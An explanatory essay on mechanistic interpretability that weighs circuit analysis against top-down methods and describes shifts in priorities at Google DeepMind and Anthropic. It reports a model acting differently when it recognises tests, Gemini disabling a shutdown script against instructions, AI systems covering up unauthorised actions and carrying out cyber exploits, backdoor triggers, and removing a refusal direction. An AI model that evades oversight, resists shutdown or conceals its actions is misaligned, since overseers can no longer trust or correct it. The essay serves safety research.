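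Iterative refinement is a more serious problem for circuit analysis than backup heads are. If 30 layers each move the same estimate slightly closer to the right answer, a circuit diagram will show 30 nodes with nearly the same label. "The layers gradually sharpen the estimate" would be a better explanation than the diagram. The seven Copenhagen features that Ameisen and colleagues found, each activating the next, resemble this pattern. How much of a model's work has this form is an open empirical question, and the answer could vary by task.

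### Whether complex behaviour needs its own concepts

The third objection is that a complete description of the parts may still miss what matters. Zou and colleagues take this idea from *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. In their reading, researchers must also study complex phenomena from the top down, with units of analysis suited to that level.

Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but he denied that someone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. One of his examples compares ammonia with sugar. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid of atoms that turns inside out tens of billions of times a second, as quantum mechanics leads physicists to expect. A sugar molecule is much larger, and it stays in one of its two mirror-image forms. Someone who knew only the laws and the behaviour of small molecules would be unlikely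 to predict this, though physicists can explain it once they have seen it.

This is a good argument against trying to understand a model by reading its weights with no idea of what the model does, but circuit researchers rarely work that way. They usually choose a behaviour first, as Wang and colleagues did, and then look for the parts that produce it, which Anderson's argument allows.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare AI models to complex systems such as the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following individual molecules. They also doubt that anyone can compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation that a person can grasp. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and is also an author of *Representation Engineering*.

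Neural networks differ from the weather in two ways that weaken the comparison. Averages such as temperature and pressure work because gas molecules are interchangeable, so it does not matter which ones are moving fast. Training makes neurons different, so averaging a neuron for Colorado with a neuron for the Titanic would discard what each does. A developer can also read every weight in a network, while meteorologists cannot measure every molecule in the air.

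The argument from compression is better. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, about as much as the text of two million long novels. No short explanation could capture all of it. One reply is that much of the content is probably knowledge of particular things, which a general account of the model can leave out, just as a person can understand how a library works without having read the books. But such an account could easily leave out important details too, such as the hidden 2024 trigger in Hubinger and colleagues' models.

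Top-down research has also produced results. To find a concept in a model, Zou and colleagues design prompts that vary in the concept or ask the model to act it out, record the activity across many units, and fit a linear model to find the direction associated with the concept. By using such directions to make models more honest, they improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the model's normal performance. They did this without using labelled examples or tracing a circuit.

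The result shows that honesty, or something correlated with it, is a useful variable for controlling a model, but it doesn't show how the model computes that variable. A circuit might explain where the direction gets its value and which later components use it.

David Barack and John Krakauer, who favour the population view of the brain, concede that structured activity across a population does not by itself count against the node-to-node view. It does so only if explanations in terms of local connections fail.

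The weights of an artificial network always provide a local account of its behaviour, so such an account can fail only by being too long or too tangled to be useful. By that standard, local accounts have worked well for simple behaviours such as closing a quotation mark, and partly for planning a rhyme. Nobody has a comparable account of honesty, but few researchers have tried to trace a full circuit for anything that complex, so the lack of one is weaker evidence against circuit analysis than a failed attempt would be.

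Top-down and bottom-up approaches can also be combined. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found one direction in each of 13 chat models that controls whether the model refuses a harmful request. Removing it made the models comply. A bottom-up researcher could trace which heads and neurons write to this direction to explain how the model computes it.

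### Google DeepMind's change of direction

The fourth objection, about usefulness, has had the most influence on what researchers do. In a 2025 essay, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the field's aim as something like a highly precise MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He thought recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track. Later that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from this kind of aim.

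The team's essay carries some weight because of who wrote it. Its authors include Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, whose work on modular addition, activation patching and automated circuit discovery helped create the approach they were now leaving. They write that they were disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, both their own and other people's. Besides self-repair and the growing use of long, sampled outputs, they name three obstacles:

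- Models may spread features over several layers at once, which makes superposition harder to untangle.
- SAEs and similar methods leave a large approximation error that shows no sign of going away.
- Networks that are interpretable by design show no sign of becoming cheap enough for frontier models.

Google DeepMind researchers say they can't rule out that reverse-engineering would succeed with more time and investment. They consider it "one bet among several" and argue that one more researcher would usually do more good elsewhere. They instead recommend choosing a goal that matters for safety, finding a measurable *proxy task* that tracks it, and trying the simplest methods first.

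The team's experience with SAEs explains why it cares so much about proxy tasks. During 2024, the team measured progress on SAEs by how accurately a given number of features could reconstruct a model's activations. The scores improved, but the researchers could not say what an improvement meant, how much error was acceptable, or what an analyst could do with an SAE once the error was low enough. They learned more from testing specific predictions. For example, they expected a classifier built on a few SAE features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget things. They were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that represent whether a model knows facts about a person.

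The team's main example of useful work comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. Anthropic's researchers then used a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that they add to or subtract from a model's activations. Researchers can make one by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting prompt. If the activations are (2, 8, 1) when a prompt looks like a test and (2, 5, 1) when it doesn't, the vector is (0, 3, 0), and subtracting it should make the model treat a test more like an ordinary request. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted their steering vector, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

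The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAE features did no better despite years of work on them. This counts against the idea that researchers must decompose a model before they can control it. But when nobody understands the mechanism, it is hard to know why an intervention works. Subtracting a vector could make a model behave worse for reasons unrelated to recognising tests. Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of this kind of research, and a good account of how the model recognises tests and acts on that recognition would help.

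A second example needed no access to the model's internals. Google DeepMind's researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and saw that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

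The team also advises against research on tiny models such as GPT-2 small without an especially good reason, since the findings may be quirks that don't carry over to larger models. This affects much of the evidence about circuits, because researchers have studied the Mary-and-John sentences most closely in GPT-2 small.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus on a long-term plan to fully understand the mechanisms of models by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In the year before the update, it concentrated on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its current priorities include detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the root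 causes of unwanted behaviour. The team still does basic science, including new work that describes models at different levels of abstraction.

The first reasons Lindsey gives concern demand for the team's help, not the failure of circuits. AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. People investigating these incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability researchers.

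Lindsey also worries that models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens one argument for simple methods. The Gemini investigation was quick because the model had written down what confused it, and investigators can't count on such a record if future models do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

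Less readable reasoning strengthens the case for looking inside models, but not necessarily for circuit analysis. The monitoring methods that Lindsey describes inspect a model's activations directly, and a deception detector can be useful even if nobody knows how the model came to deceive. Circuit analysis would become more important if such detectors failed in ways that only knowledge of the mechanism could predict.

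### The case for full understanding

A few days after Google DeepMind's essay, Leo Gao, lead author on OpenAI's study of weight-sparse transformers, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, in which he gave two main reasons to keep aiming for full understanding.

Knowing the mechanism helps when several explanations fit the same behaviour, as they would if a model were scheming. Gao compares this to debugging a program. A programmer can print a few values and guess what went wrong, but this takes many attempts and can mislead. A debugger shows the program's internal state as it runs, so the programmer quickly notices several false assumptions.

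The second reason is that future AI systems may differ greatly from current ones. If researchers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working. They can see that a steering vector worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without learning why it worked or when it would fail.

Gao also thinks the ambitious programme has good ways to measure its progress, because circuits have become simpler and more faithful. The Google DeepMind researchers would not accept this measure on its own, because they want to judge reverse-engineering, like everything else, by what it achieves on tasks. But they accept a falsifiable prediction about a model as a proxy task, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. Gao and colleagues used their bracket-counting circuit to make a successful prediction, which meets both standards, although the model was very small.

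Others object to judging all interpretability research by its results on tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods add overhead and then have to compete with methods that never look inside the model. The projects that survive are those that perform better, whether or not they produced any understanding. The essay's example is methods that use a second model to describe activations in words. An analyst can't trace which part of an activation led to the description, and the description may include content that the activation doesn't contain. The essay concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving results on tasks.

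The incentive is real, but that doesn't show the comparison with simpler methods is unfair. A company that wants to detect deception has no reason to prefer a method that detects less of it. The argument works better for basic research, where nobody yet knows what the results will be useful for. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the examples of Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have planned their discoveries by asking which ones would be useful within ten years.

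The essay's authors expected this objection and concede that it might be right. They disagree about how much undirected research there should be, but agree that part of the field should do it. They reply that researchers enjoy following their curiosity and so already do it too much. They suggest exploring for a fixed period, often two weeks, and then checking whether the results are useful for anything. Two weeks would be too short for some projects. For example, the sparse models that Gao and colleagues studied needed a new training method before anyone could trace a circuit in them.

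Cammarata makes a different argument for continuing. He thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, part of Google DeepMind's case weakens, because superposition and SAE errors matter less to someone who studies the neurons themselves. The problems of coverage, self-repair and long outputs would remain. Also, as testingthewaters notes, nobody outside the leading labs can check whether his findings hold for the labs' private architectures.

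### Whether understanding makes models safer

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They see a clear need for this understanding, because behavioural safety measures can miss a model that only appears to be aligned. They also warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow.

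But they write that it is unclear whether today's mechanistic approaches are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They discuss using these approaches to edit what a model knows, steer it and monitor it, and they treat mechanistic interpretability as one methodology among many.

Interpretability could also do harm. Partial or incorrect explanations can create false confidence, methods can fail once a model is in use, attackers can exploit what researchers learn, and the work takes resources from other kinds of safety research. False confidence is a particular danger with circuits. If a developer traced how a model refuses dangerous requests and found nothing wrong, they would still know little about how it handles a request processed through a different pathway.
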